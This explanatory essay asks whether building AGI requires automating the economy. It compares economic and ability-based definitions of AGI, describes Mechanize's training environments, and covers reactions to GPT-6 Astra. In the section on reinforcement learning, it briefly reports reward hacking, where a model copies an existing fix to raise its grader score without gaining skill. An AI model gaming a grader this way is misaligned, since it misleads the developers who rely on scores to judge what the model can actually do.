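# Is automating the economy a necessary goal for building AGI?

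## What would it mean for economic automation to be a necessary goal?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly the breadth of human ability. Researchers disagree about how to define it precisely, and one influential definition ties it to paid work. The charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The wording dates from April 2018, when The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered the new charter. Seven years later, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that makes training tasks for AI laboratories, went further and announced that they wanted to enable "the full automation of the economy".

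Building AGI and automating the economy may be one project, as the two statements together suggest. But the charter refers to most work and Mechanize's announcement to all of it, and a company can describe a finished system by what it could do without planning to replace anybody. Whether a developer who wants AGI must also want to automate the economy depends on what "want", "must" and "automate" mean, and it is easy to switch between meanings when arguing about it.

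### Goal, route and result

Automation is the goal for some developers, who build AI to replace human labour across the economy.

Automation can also be a means to another goal. A laboratory that wants AGI in order to cure diseases might sell a customer-service program to pay for its research, or train its models on bookkeeping because it is good practice. Either would automate some work, but the laboratory would stop if it found a better way to raise money or train its models.

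Automation can also be a result of building AGI, because employers find uses for it once it exists. Suppose a university group builds an AGI only to prove theorems. A system with human breadth could also draft contracts and keep accounts. If it did so cheaply, law firms and accountants would start to use it, and jobs would disappear even though the group had not set out to remove them.

Something milder may already be happening. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, cites early evidence that shows no effect of AI on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. These labour-market signs would look the same whether or not AI developers had meant to replace junior writers.

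Even a correct forecast that AGI will end up doing all paid work would not show that its builders had to aim for that result. Similarly, if every laboratory needed revenue from automated call centres to build AGI, some automation would be unavoidable, but it would not follow that anyone had to aim to automate the whole economy.

### Four meanings of "necessary"

Automation is necessary for AGI only if AGI cannot come about without it. That is a much stronger claim than that automation helps, or that it is the quickest way, or that most laboratories have chosen it. A single counterexample would defeat it. What would count as a counterexample depends on the reason someone gives for the necessity, and there are four such reasons:

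1. By definition: a system that cannot do most paid work does not count as AGI, so whoever aims at AGI aims at that ability. This fails if researchers have a workable definition of AGI that a system could meet without being able to do most paid work.
2. For money: AGI costs so much that only the prospect of replacing workers can pay for it. This fails if a developer reaches AGI on other funds.
3. For learning: an AI gains general ability only by practising the tasks of paid work. This fails if a system becomes general through training that contains little or no such work.
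4. For proof: only results in paid work can show that an AI is general. This fails if a test with no paid work in it reliably predicts how well systems cope with unfamiliar tasks, jobs included.

Any of these could be true while the others are false, though the answer to one can bear on another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by what each counts as the achievement, such as performing tasks, replacing human workers, or learning new skills efficiently. It concludes that under an economic definition, nobody can settle whether AGI has arrived without evidence that machines are replacing human labour. Someone who accepts the charter's wording therefore has a reason to look for proof of AGI in paid work that someone who defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns does not have. This classification is one researcher's proposal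 and has not been independently tested.

The claim about money starts from the cost of development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computing power, data and staff needed to develop a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, concedes that the company looks odd for "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small". Developers need some source of money, but to show that automating the economy is necessary, one would have to show that no other source would do.

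If a model practised thousands of office tasks and still failed at unfamiliar ones, that would refute the claim that practice on work is sufficient for learning, but not the claim in the list, which is that such practice is necessary.

The claim about proof is appealing because test scores before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Whether better tests could close this gap without using tasks from people's jobs is a separate question.

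There is not yet an undisputed AGI whose funding and training can be studied, so the evidence on both has to be indirect, from systems that at least some people think fall short of AGI.

### Tasks, jobs and the whole economy

"Automate" can refer to anything from one task to the entire labour market. Radiology, the interpretation of X-rays and other medical scans, shows how wide that range is. CheXNet, a model released in 2017, could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists, according to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* in Works in Progress. But detecting pneumonia is only one task, and most of the radiology models Mousa describes answer one question about one type of image. A doctor would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's scans.

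Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. A study that followed radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They also supervised examinations, explained results to other doctors and sometimes to patients, taught trainees, and checked which scans their colleagues had ordered. The figure probably understates the share for a typical radiologist because, as a reader's comment beneath the article points out, the total included meals, as well as teaching and image-guided procedures that many radiologists never do. Still, a machine that read every scan perfectly would leave much of the job undone. Machines have automated the job only when they can do all of it, or when a hospital has rearranged the work so that nobody needs to do the rest.

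Automating most jobs means that machines can do the work of most occupations without human workers. Full automation means that they can do all paid work, including physical work, without human workers. A program that could do every office task on a computer would not meet this definition, because it could not fix a pipe.

Forecasts of automation can differ greatly depending on whether the question is about tasks or occupations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about both. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For machines being able to take over every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116, about 70 years later. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The forecasts are now old, but the gap is still a good reason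 to word such questions carefully.

The survey also distinguished feasibility, meaning whether AI could do a job, from adoption, meaning whether anyone uses it to do that job. Respondents were explicitly instructed to think only of feasibility and to treat an occupation as fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers".

Radiology again shows the difference between feasibility and adoption. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the head of New York City's public hospital system told a conference it could replace a great many radiologists with AI if regulation allowed. This is a claim of feasibility without adoption, but the executive also expected large savings, and the supporting example was a single task, detecting breast cancer. Some of the barriers are to adoption. American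 regulators hold software that works without a doctor to a higher standard than software that assists one, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that no physician has reviewed. But Works in Progress also describes tools whose accuracy fell by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals, which is a limit on feasibility that a change in the law would not remove.

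Employment figures alone don't show how capable AI is. *This job has become the ultimate case study* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that 1,041 of the 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices with US approval early this year were for radiology. Yet official projections had employment in the field growing by 5% between 2024 and 2034, against 3% for all occupations. An outsider who saw only the job numbers could not tell whether the machines were inadequate, hospitals were slow to use them, or cheaper scans had led doctors to order more.

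Researchers have also made the opposite mistake of assuming that firms will adopt automation because it is feasible. *Skill-driven Recommendations for Job Transition Pathways* (2020) gives the example of Frey and Osborne's prominent estimate that about 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. They relied on a small panel of machine-learning experts to judge which of 70 jobs machines could do completely, and they assumed that firms would quickly put the machines to use.

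The charter defines AGI by what a system can do, so a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work would qualify even if all of those humans kept their jobs.

### How developers make current models

Today's leading models are neural networks, large webs of simple calculating units. A network stores what it has learned in the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, and training adjusts those weights.

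In the first stage, pretraining, developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, often with images and sound as well. With text, the network predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make each error less likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge of language and the world. Developers have not yet trained it for a particular job, though people wrote much of its training text at work.

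Developers then refine the base model by training it to imitate good answers and by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, a simple program or another AI model.

The attempts often take place in an RL environment, a simulated setting with tasks and an automatic grader. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, give the example of an imitation of Excel. Inside it, the model receives a table of raw sales data and an instruction to summarise revenue by region, and the grader compares its summary with a correct one. The model tries the same task many times, and training strengthens the methods that worked.

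If a model's attempts at a task all fail or all succeed, common forms of RL have nothing to compare and the model learns nothing. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted tasks on which a model succeeds at least once in 64 or 128 tries. The grader also has to be reliable. A model asked to fix a bug may find a later version of the code that already contains the fix and copy it. This raises the model's score without improving its skill, a problem known as reward hacking.

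RL of this kind began with mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Labs have since extended it to office work such as expense reports, customer records and slides. Mechanize sells labs environments for this kind of training, currently mainly in software engineering. The claim that AI needs paid work in order to learn depends largely on generalisation, which is how far practice on such tasks improves a model's performance on tasks unlike them.

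Deployment means putting a system to use outside the laboratory. Developers first combine the model with other software. ChatGPT, for instance, joins several models to a chat window, web access and filters. An AI agent is a model with tools such as a web browser and a memory, which it uses to pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. Deployment brings in revenue. It also lets developers study how people use the system and where it fails, then adjust it without repeating all of pretraining. Altman describes OpenAI's approach as releasing systems in stages and learning from their use in the world. The developers do most of this learning. A current model does not ordinarily get better at a job by doing it for a month, as a new employee would, unless someone trains it further on what happened.

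Developers can also keep a system for their own use, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as internal deployment. A laboratory might have a model write code for its successor long before any outside company can use it.

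## Is economic automation part of what AGI means?

Definitions of AGI are broadly of two kinds. Economic definitions are based on jobs, pay or profit, while ability definitions describe what a system can do or learn, whether or not anyone would pay for it. One workable ability definition would show that automating the economy is not necessary by definition.

### Definitions that count jobs or money

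Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of AI research at Stanford University, proposed an "employment test" in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). To pass it, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress towards human-level AI. Nilsson argued for building general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than writing a separate program for each job, so he was using employment to measure the ability to learn.

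OpenAI's 2018 charter also measures AI by work, but it requires systems to outperform people, whereas Nilsson required only acceptable performance. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides the charter's definition into two requirements, breadth across different kinds of work and enough autonomy that nobody has to direct each step. The definition doesn't specify which humans the systems have to outperform or how to weigh different kinds of work.

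*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes the "Economic Turing Test" of Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The name refers to Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine by whether it can pass for a person in conversation. In Mann's version, an AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the employer decides to hire it. Mann sets the bar at 50% of "money-weighted" jobs, so work on which employers spend more counts for more. He uses the test to define "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI.

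The most literal economic threshold for AGI was part of a contract. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and for years the companies' agreement provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the successive versions of this clause. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, under a 2023 agreement OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

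Profit is a poor guide to how general a system is. A company could earn $100 billion from advertising beside a mediocre chatbot, and a highly capable system might earn very little if competitors sold something similar at cost. Fletcher and Khan also ask how anyone would decide which profits an AI had "generated". They argue that a profit threshold can reward delay and vagueness, because declaring AGI moves money between the companies even when the technology hasn't changed. Definitions of AGI have also mattered in court, where Elon Musk's case against OpenAI included the claim that GPT-4 and two of its variants were already a form of AGI.

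In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and in February 2026 they said that the contract's definition of AGI had not changed. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced a revised agreement. OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison inferred from the phrase about progress that the AGI clause no longer applied. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reported that the companies had scrapped it. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the paper that Microsoft had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty".

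The Irish Times reports that the clause defined AGI using the charter's wording rather than the profit figure. It is unclear how the two were related, but Microsoft's rights no longer depend on either.

### Definitions that measure ability

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They expressed this as a formula:

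$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- π is the agent, meaning anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Υ(π) is its intelligence.
- μ is one environment, such as a maze or a game, which gives the agent rewards for reaching goals. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate.
- V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale with a maximum of 1.
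- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates it.

The agent's intelligence is the sum of its results in all environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. An environment whose shortest program is 3 bits long has a weight of 2⁻³, or 1/8, while one that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. Nobody can use the formula as a practical test, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method for calculating the length of the shortest program. But it defines intelligence precisely without referring to economics. Simulating a hospital or a law office would take a very long program, so success at real jobs would barely affect an agent's score.

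François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skill, rather than skill itself. He objected to judging intelligence by skill because, as Fletcher and Khan summarise it, developers can "buy" performance with large quantities of data. Suppose two systems keep accounts equally well, but one learned from ten worked examples and the other from ten million. An employer might not care about the difference, but Chollet would call the first far more intelligent, provided it had not started with more built-in knowledge of accounting.

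Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a scale in *Levels of AGI* (2023). A system at the "Emerging" level matches or slightly exceeds an unskilled person across a wide range of tasks. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The tasks are cognitive and don't require physical ability. Under one of the paper's principles, a system reaches a level once it is shown to be capable of the tasks, even if it hasn't been deployed, because laws or public dislike can hold back adoption.

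Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide cognition into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adapt tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The models did well in the areas that depend most on knowledge and badly at storing long-term memories.

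A system could meet the last of these definitions without meeting the charter's. A well-educated adult can't step into most jobs and outperform the people who do them. Surgeons, welders and tax lawyers all need years of training, and no one outperforms other people at most paid work. The charter's definition therefore requires more than human versatility. A system as versatile as an adult might go on to learn many occupations, but it would qualify as AGI under the ten-domain definition before it had learned them.

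OpenAI has also described AGI in non-economic terms, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found that the principles Altman published in April put less weight on AGI than the charter had.

### Is work a good measure?

The best argument for an economic definition is that it measures something people outside AI research care about. A government preparing for unemployment would learn much more from hearing that software can do an insurance assessor's job for a tenth of the salary than from a machine's score on a memory test. Work is also harder to fake than an exam, since an employer who pays for bad bookkeeping will eventually find out. And because paid work is so varied, a single system that could do most of it would need a wide range of abilities.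 Success would therefore be good evidence of breadth, even for someone who isn't interested in the economic effects.

But wages depend on much more than the difficulty of the work. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that economic value also depends on labour markets, regulation, institutions and what a society chooses to reward. In her view, the charter's definition favours productivity over care, responsibility and ethical judgement. The definition includes a nanny's work but not a parent's, even if they do the same things with equal skill. Pricing unpaid work at the cost of hiring someone to do it could fix this, but the measure would still rise and fall with wages.

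A definition of AGI based on valuable work also has no fixed content, because automation changes which work is valuable. In *On the "economic definition" of AGI* (2024), the computer scientist Julian Togelius objects that once machines outperform people at some kind of work, that work becomes less valuable and people find other work to do. A thousand years ago, hardly anyone could have imagined a rheumatologist or a software developer.

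Farming shows how much this matters. More than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture, as an anonymous software engineer points out in *ParrotRobot's Shortform* (ParrotRobot, 2025) on the discussion forum LessWrong. Suppose 60 of every 100 workers farm, the other 40 have other jobs, and everyone earns the same. Engineers then build machines that do all the farm work better than people can.

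Machines now outperform humans at 60% of economically valuable work, measured by the original list of jobs and the original weights. That is "most", so tractors and combine harvesters would meet this part of the charter's definition. But the 60 farmers move to factories, shops and offices, food becomes cheap, and eventually farm work makes up 2% of the value of all work. On a new list drawn up then, the same machines outperform humans at only 2% of the work, even though they are as capable as before.

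ParrotRobot prefers the new list, under which AI counts as AGI only if it can still do more than half of valuable work after the economy has adjusted. Another user, robo, defends using today's values. Robo argues that someone in 1800 who learned that mechanised farming and top hats each make up a tiny share of the modern economy would wrongly conclude that neither invention had mattered. Robo also worries about AI that does all remote work so cheaply that hardly any money is spent on it, while human manual labour remains expensive. ParrotRobot answers that, under a fixed list, fifty years of ordinary software that gradually took over half of today's tasks would count as AGI.

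Both complaints are justified. A collection of specialised machines can qualify under a fixed list of jobs even though none of them could learn a new one. If the list changes over time, a very capable system can fail because its work has become too cheap to count for much.

Togelius goes further and calls it "preposterous" to claim that any technology would beat people at whatever work they invented in response to it. This is less convincing, because his evidence comes from machines that could not retrain. A threshing machine could not move to factory work as the farmhands did, but a system with human breadth might learn a new occupation as quickly as people did. Togelius is more convincing when he says that the economic definition is relative to a time and place. A language model sent back to a medieval village would have the same abilities it has now but little economic value, because it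 could not sow or milk and the village could support only a few people who did nothing but give advice.

### Does the economic definition imply an automated economy?

Suppose that, despite these problems, a developer adopts the charter's definition. That still doesn't commit the developer to automating the economy.

"Most" could mean just over half. If desk work made up 51% of all paid work by value, a program that was better than people at all of it would qualify as AGI, and plumbers, nurses and cooks could carry on as before. Even people whom machines outperform can keep their jobs. Computers have played better chess than the world champion since the late 1990s, but professional players still make a living because audiences want to watch people play.

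The gap remains even if machines can do everything. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy with AGI in a stricter sense than the charter's: computers can perform all valuable work, and can control machinery where the work is physical. Restrepo, an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, starts from an equation for the amount of any one kind of work that gets done:

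$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

Here *L* is the work people do, *Q* is the computing power spent on the task, and α is the computing power needed to replicate one unit of human work. If α is infinite, machines cannot do the task however much computing power they use. AGI has arrived when α is finite for every kind of work. But α can be finite and still very large, so AGI makes it possible to automate everything, but not necessarily worthwhile.

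What happens next depends on whether the work is a bottleneck. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and if it doesn't, its value rises without limit. Restrepo's possible examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while the rest of the economy grows, without becoming extremely expensive. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, design and customer support as examples.

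In the model, computing power keeps growing but the supply of human workers does not. If only people did some bottleneck task, growth would stall, so the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. Some supplementary work may stay with people permanently. If replicating an hour of a potter's work takes 1,000 units of computing power, and each unit would produce 5 cents of value elsewhere, replacing the potter for an hour costs $50. If potters charge $30 an hour, nobody will replace them, even though a machine could make the pots. This can remain true as computing power grows, because in the model the value of each unit settles at a constant level above zero.

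People can also keep working in bottleneck jobs alongside machines, for a wage equal to the value of the computing power their work saves. Total wages are still higher than before AGI, although their share of national income shrinks towards zero.

These results follow from assuming that the economy is competitive and that some work is supplementary, not from data about real occupations. If all work were a bottleneck, Restrepo's argument would imply that machines would eventually do some of every kind of work. He offers his lists of jobs only as illustrations, and companies already sell chatbots for customer support, which he lists as work that might stay human. Still, one consistent model is enough to show that "AI can do all paid work" does not logically imply "AI does all paid work".

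An automated economy also wouldn't imply AGI if AGI means one general system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described an alternative in which developers automate AI development and use it to produce a growing collection of services, each with a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a bridge. One of these services develops new services, so a customer with an unfamiliar problem could get a tool for it without needing a machine that understood everything. Together the services could cover every job in the economy, even though each could do only a small part of the work.

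Whether Drexler's collection of services counts as AGI depends on the definition. He presents the whole collection as a form of general intelligence. The charter refers to "systems", in the plural, so the services might together meet its definition. They would not meet a definition that requires a single system to be as versatile as an educated adult.

Developers have so far moved in the other direction. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI showed a single model formatting a legal contract, building a 3D game and booking a tennis court. This is evidence against Drexler's picture as a forecast of how AI would develop, but it doesn't affect the logical point, which the farm machines also illustrate on a smaller scale.

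### Which definitions did people apply to GPT-6 Astra?

The same system can count as AGI under one definition but not another. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that current generative AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under definitions based on task performance but failed under those based on a scale of capabilities, a psychological profile or efficiency of learning. It could not be settled under economic definitions, for lack of evidence that AI was substituting for labour. A sixth position was to doubt the whole concept of AGI and reject the yes-or-no question.

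The charter's wording does not require AI to replace workers, though, so a blind comparison between AI and professionals across enough occupations could settle whether AI meets its definition. Aguilera Briones also recommends asking who wrote a definition, who profits from the result of applying it, and who has the authority to certify or revise it.

These questions became topical on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Fried reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI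 Eras Tour* (2026). OpenAI's launch materials contained no formal claim of AGI.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells OpenAI the chips it uses to train its models, posted that "AGI has arrived". Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reported the post and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's objection that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition.

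Some of those who said yes did have a definition. Forrester defined AGI in August 2025 as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, it later judged that Astra had reached the first of four stages. Astra wrote its own tools but lost whatever it learned when a session ended, and Forrester called collaboration the weakest of the three abilities. The first stage requires a system only to be effective within a specific domain under close supervision, which is far short of human breadth.

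The sceptics set the bar higher. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, took AGI to mean matching all human cognitive capabilities. He told Information Age that he expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do but Astra could not. Marcus judged that Astra met one or two points of his own ten-point definition. Forrester complained that Marcus had switched from the standard in *A Definition of AGI*, which he had helped to write, to a list of requirements from a bet. Several of these, Forrester argued, looked more like superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond the human level.

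ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests how well AI copes with unfamiliar games, had just recorded an exceptional result for Astra but declined to call the model AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it declined because closed puzzles with fixed rules do not capture the open-endedness of the real world. Johnson did not accept the claim either, because she thought no definition of AGI was stable enough to test it against.

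The newspaper Business Standard compared Astra with the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. It judged that Astra had moved closer to the required autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model, and cited scores of 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. Neither figure comes with a human score for comparison, so neither shows that Astra outperforms the people who do such work.

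In the remarks these outlets reported, neither Brockman nor Huang argued that Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Walsh and ARC Prize based their doubts on what Astra could do, and nobody in the dispute cited how many workers it had replaced. Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting that it was "sort of" here. Walsh agreed that it is a marketing term but said it matters a lot to OpenAI, which he thinks has to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

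## Why do some developers make automation the goal?

Wanting AGI does not, by definition, mean wanting an automated economy. Developers who want both have other reasons, and the founders of Mechanize have been unusually open about theirs. They point to the money the world spends on wages and to the abundance that machines could produce. They also believe that full automation is inevitable, that anyone who holds back will lose out to competitors, and that AI can learn the abilities it lacks by practising work.

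### Mechanize and its customers

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil launched Mechanize in San Francisco in April 2025. All three came from Epoch AI, which Besiroglu had co-founded. Their backers included Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up on*, the company had about 35 people in August 2026 and had raised $9.1 million earlier that year at a valuation of $500 million.

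Mechanize leaves model training to its customers, "the leading AI labs". Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) reported that Anthropic was working with Mechanize. One engineer reportedly spends about a week on each training task, mostly making the grader fair and hard for a model to cheat. The company started with software because code is easy to grade.

Barnett estimated that automating jobs done on a computer would take 10 to 20 years, and the other two founders estimated 20 to 30, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents to fully automate*. Automating the whole economy could take longer because it includes physical work.

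In August 2026 Google was discussing a deal worth about $1.5 billion to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) explained that Google's coding agents had a weaker reputation than those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The following month the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home), in *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), relayed a Business Insider report that Google had completed the hiring. Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed that he had joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than ten engineers had reportedly moved too. Mechanize was expected to continue under a new chief executive.

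Google wanted better coding models and could buy help from people who wanted to automate everything. The reported deal does not commit Google to their goal.

### Wages and abundance

The simplest motive is commercial. Barnett and colleagues estimated total pay at around $18 trillion a year in the US and $60 trillion worldwide, and called the potential market "absurdly large". If an AI system took over 1% of paid work in the US and its developer charged a fifth of the wages it replaced, the developer would collect about $36 billion a year.

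The $60 trillion wage bill is a poor estimate of what developers could earn. If two companies sell equally good AI bookkeepers, each can win customers by cutting its price, until the price is close to the cost of running the software. Most of the savings then go to the firms that need bookkeeping, or to their customers. Even a small fraction of $60 trillion would be an enormous business, which helps explain why investors are interested. But a developer less interested in that money might still be able to build AGI.

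The founders also expect full automation to make people much richer. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett explain how it could. Today, the supply of workers limits what an economy can produce. If machines could do the work, an economy could invest part of its output in more machines, which would increase its output again. Erdil and Barnett think growth might eventually be ten or more times faster than it is now, though their forecast is about a kind of economy that has never existed.

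In *The future of AI is already written* (October 2025), the three founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, later extended the promise to medicine. They predicted cures that could greatly lengthen the lives of billions of people, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. They expect these benefits to come from automating both research and the industries that support innovation. A laboratory that wants to cure diseases could share these hopes and disagree only about how to achieve them.

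### Inevitability and competition

In the same essay, the founders argue that nobody can prevent full automation. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. Their main evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Martin Hall in the US and Paul Héroult in France found the same method of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

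The founders think automation is more like nuclear weapons than like nuclear power or human cloning, which countries have held back, because it would offer a large advantage quickly. Nuclear power was easy to restrict, they say, because coal, gas and dams could replace it. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Cloning, they say, would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so a pause of one generation is little evidence against their view.

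Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, replied to the founders' essay point by point in *Technocalvinism*. The founders had cited the Aztecs and the Spanish as separate civilisations that arrived at similar technologies. Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. He also argues that people have steered technology before. Governments and investors supported renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels, and OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donors who did not expect a return.

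Drago's most serious complaint is that no evidence could refute the founders. If people develop a technology early, the founders can say it offered no decisive advantage, and if people never develop it, the founders can say it wasn't important. The complaint is slightly unfair, since it would surely count against the founders if firms refused to use a cheap, reliable machine worker for fifty years. But the founders set no deadline, so they can always tell doubters to wait longer.

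He also finds it odd that people who think automation is inevitable are recruiting engineers to bring it about. The founders have a consistent answer, which is that they can only hasten automation or wait for others to do it, and they want it sooner because they think it would be good. Their choice therefore depends on the expected benefits as much as on inevitability. Someone who agreed with them about aluminium and telephones but expected automation to do harm could still try to delay it.

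Inevitability does not make the automation goal necessary for AGI either. The founders claim that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose. If they are right, any particular developer's goal makes little difference.

The founders argue that competition would spread automation. They say that a country that rejected AI would quickly fall behind, and that companies that build tools to assist workers would lose to companies that replace workers. In their example, a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once with no human workers.

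As in Restrepo's model, the robots would win only if they were also cheap enough. Drago thinks tools for workers could compete with the robots, because people would pay for anything that let them keep earning a living. He wants developers to build these tools soon, while ordinary people still have money to spend. If too many people lose their jobs first, the market could shrink before the tools work well.

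Competition can make a developer train AI for paid work even if the developer doesn't want to automate the economy. Google, for example, became interested in Mechanize because its rivals had better coding agents and it needed to catch up. This pressure depends on what rivals are selling, and would change if customers or governments started paying for something else.

### Learning from work

When Barnett and colleagues launched the company, they said the AI models of the time were unreliable, lost track of long tasks and had trouble acting independently. Office workers constantly have to do what those models could not, such as coordinate with colleagues, cope with interruptions and finish projects without an exact definition of success, so the founders expected simulated offices to be good training for AI.

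The Decoder reports that they think only a combination of human examples and reinforcement learning in simulated offices will produce agents that behave like real colleagues. This claim is about how to replace an office worker, so someone could accept it and still think an AI could become general in another way.

### What the largest laboratories say they want

Google DeepMind's best-known statements of purpose are about science and health. In August 2026 its co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day management to become DeepMind's chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that his new role would let him concentrate on long-term strategy and "accelerating scientific breakthroughs", according to Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division*. He will spend part of his time on Isomorphic Labs,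 a drug-discovery company spun out of DeepMind. Hassabis has also said that "the No. 1 application of AI should be to improve human health", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist as Demis Hassabis*.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over the laboratory's daily operations, promised to "double down" on its Gemini models, research and products for users and partners. In September the company also launched the DeepMind Institute, which *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes as a forum for researchers from inside and outside Google.

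The language of OpenAI's charter is closer to Mechanize's. In the essay "Three Observations", Altman suggested that AI might resemble the transistor and spread throughout the economy, but he expected its effect on scientific progress to "surpass everything else". Erdil and Barnett quote this prediction in their Epoch AI essay as a moderate version of a view they reject.

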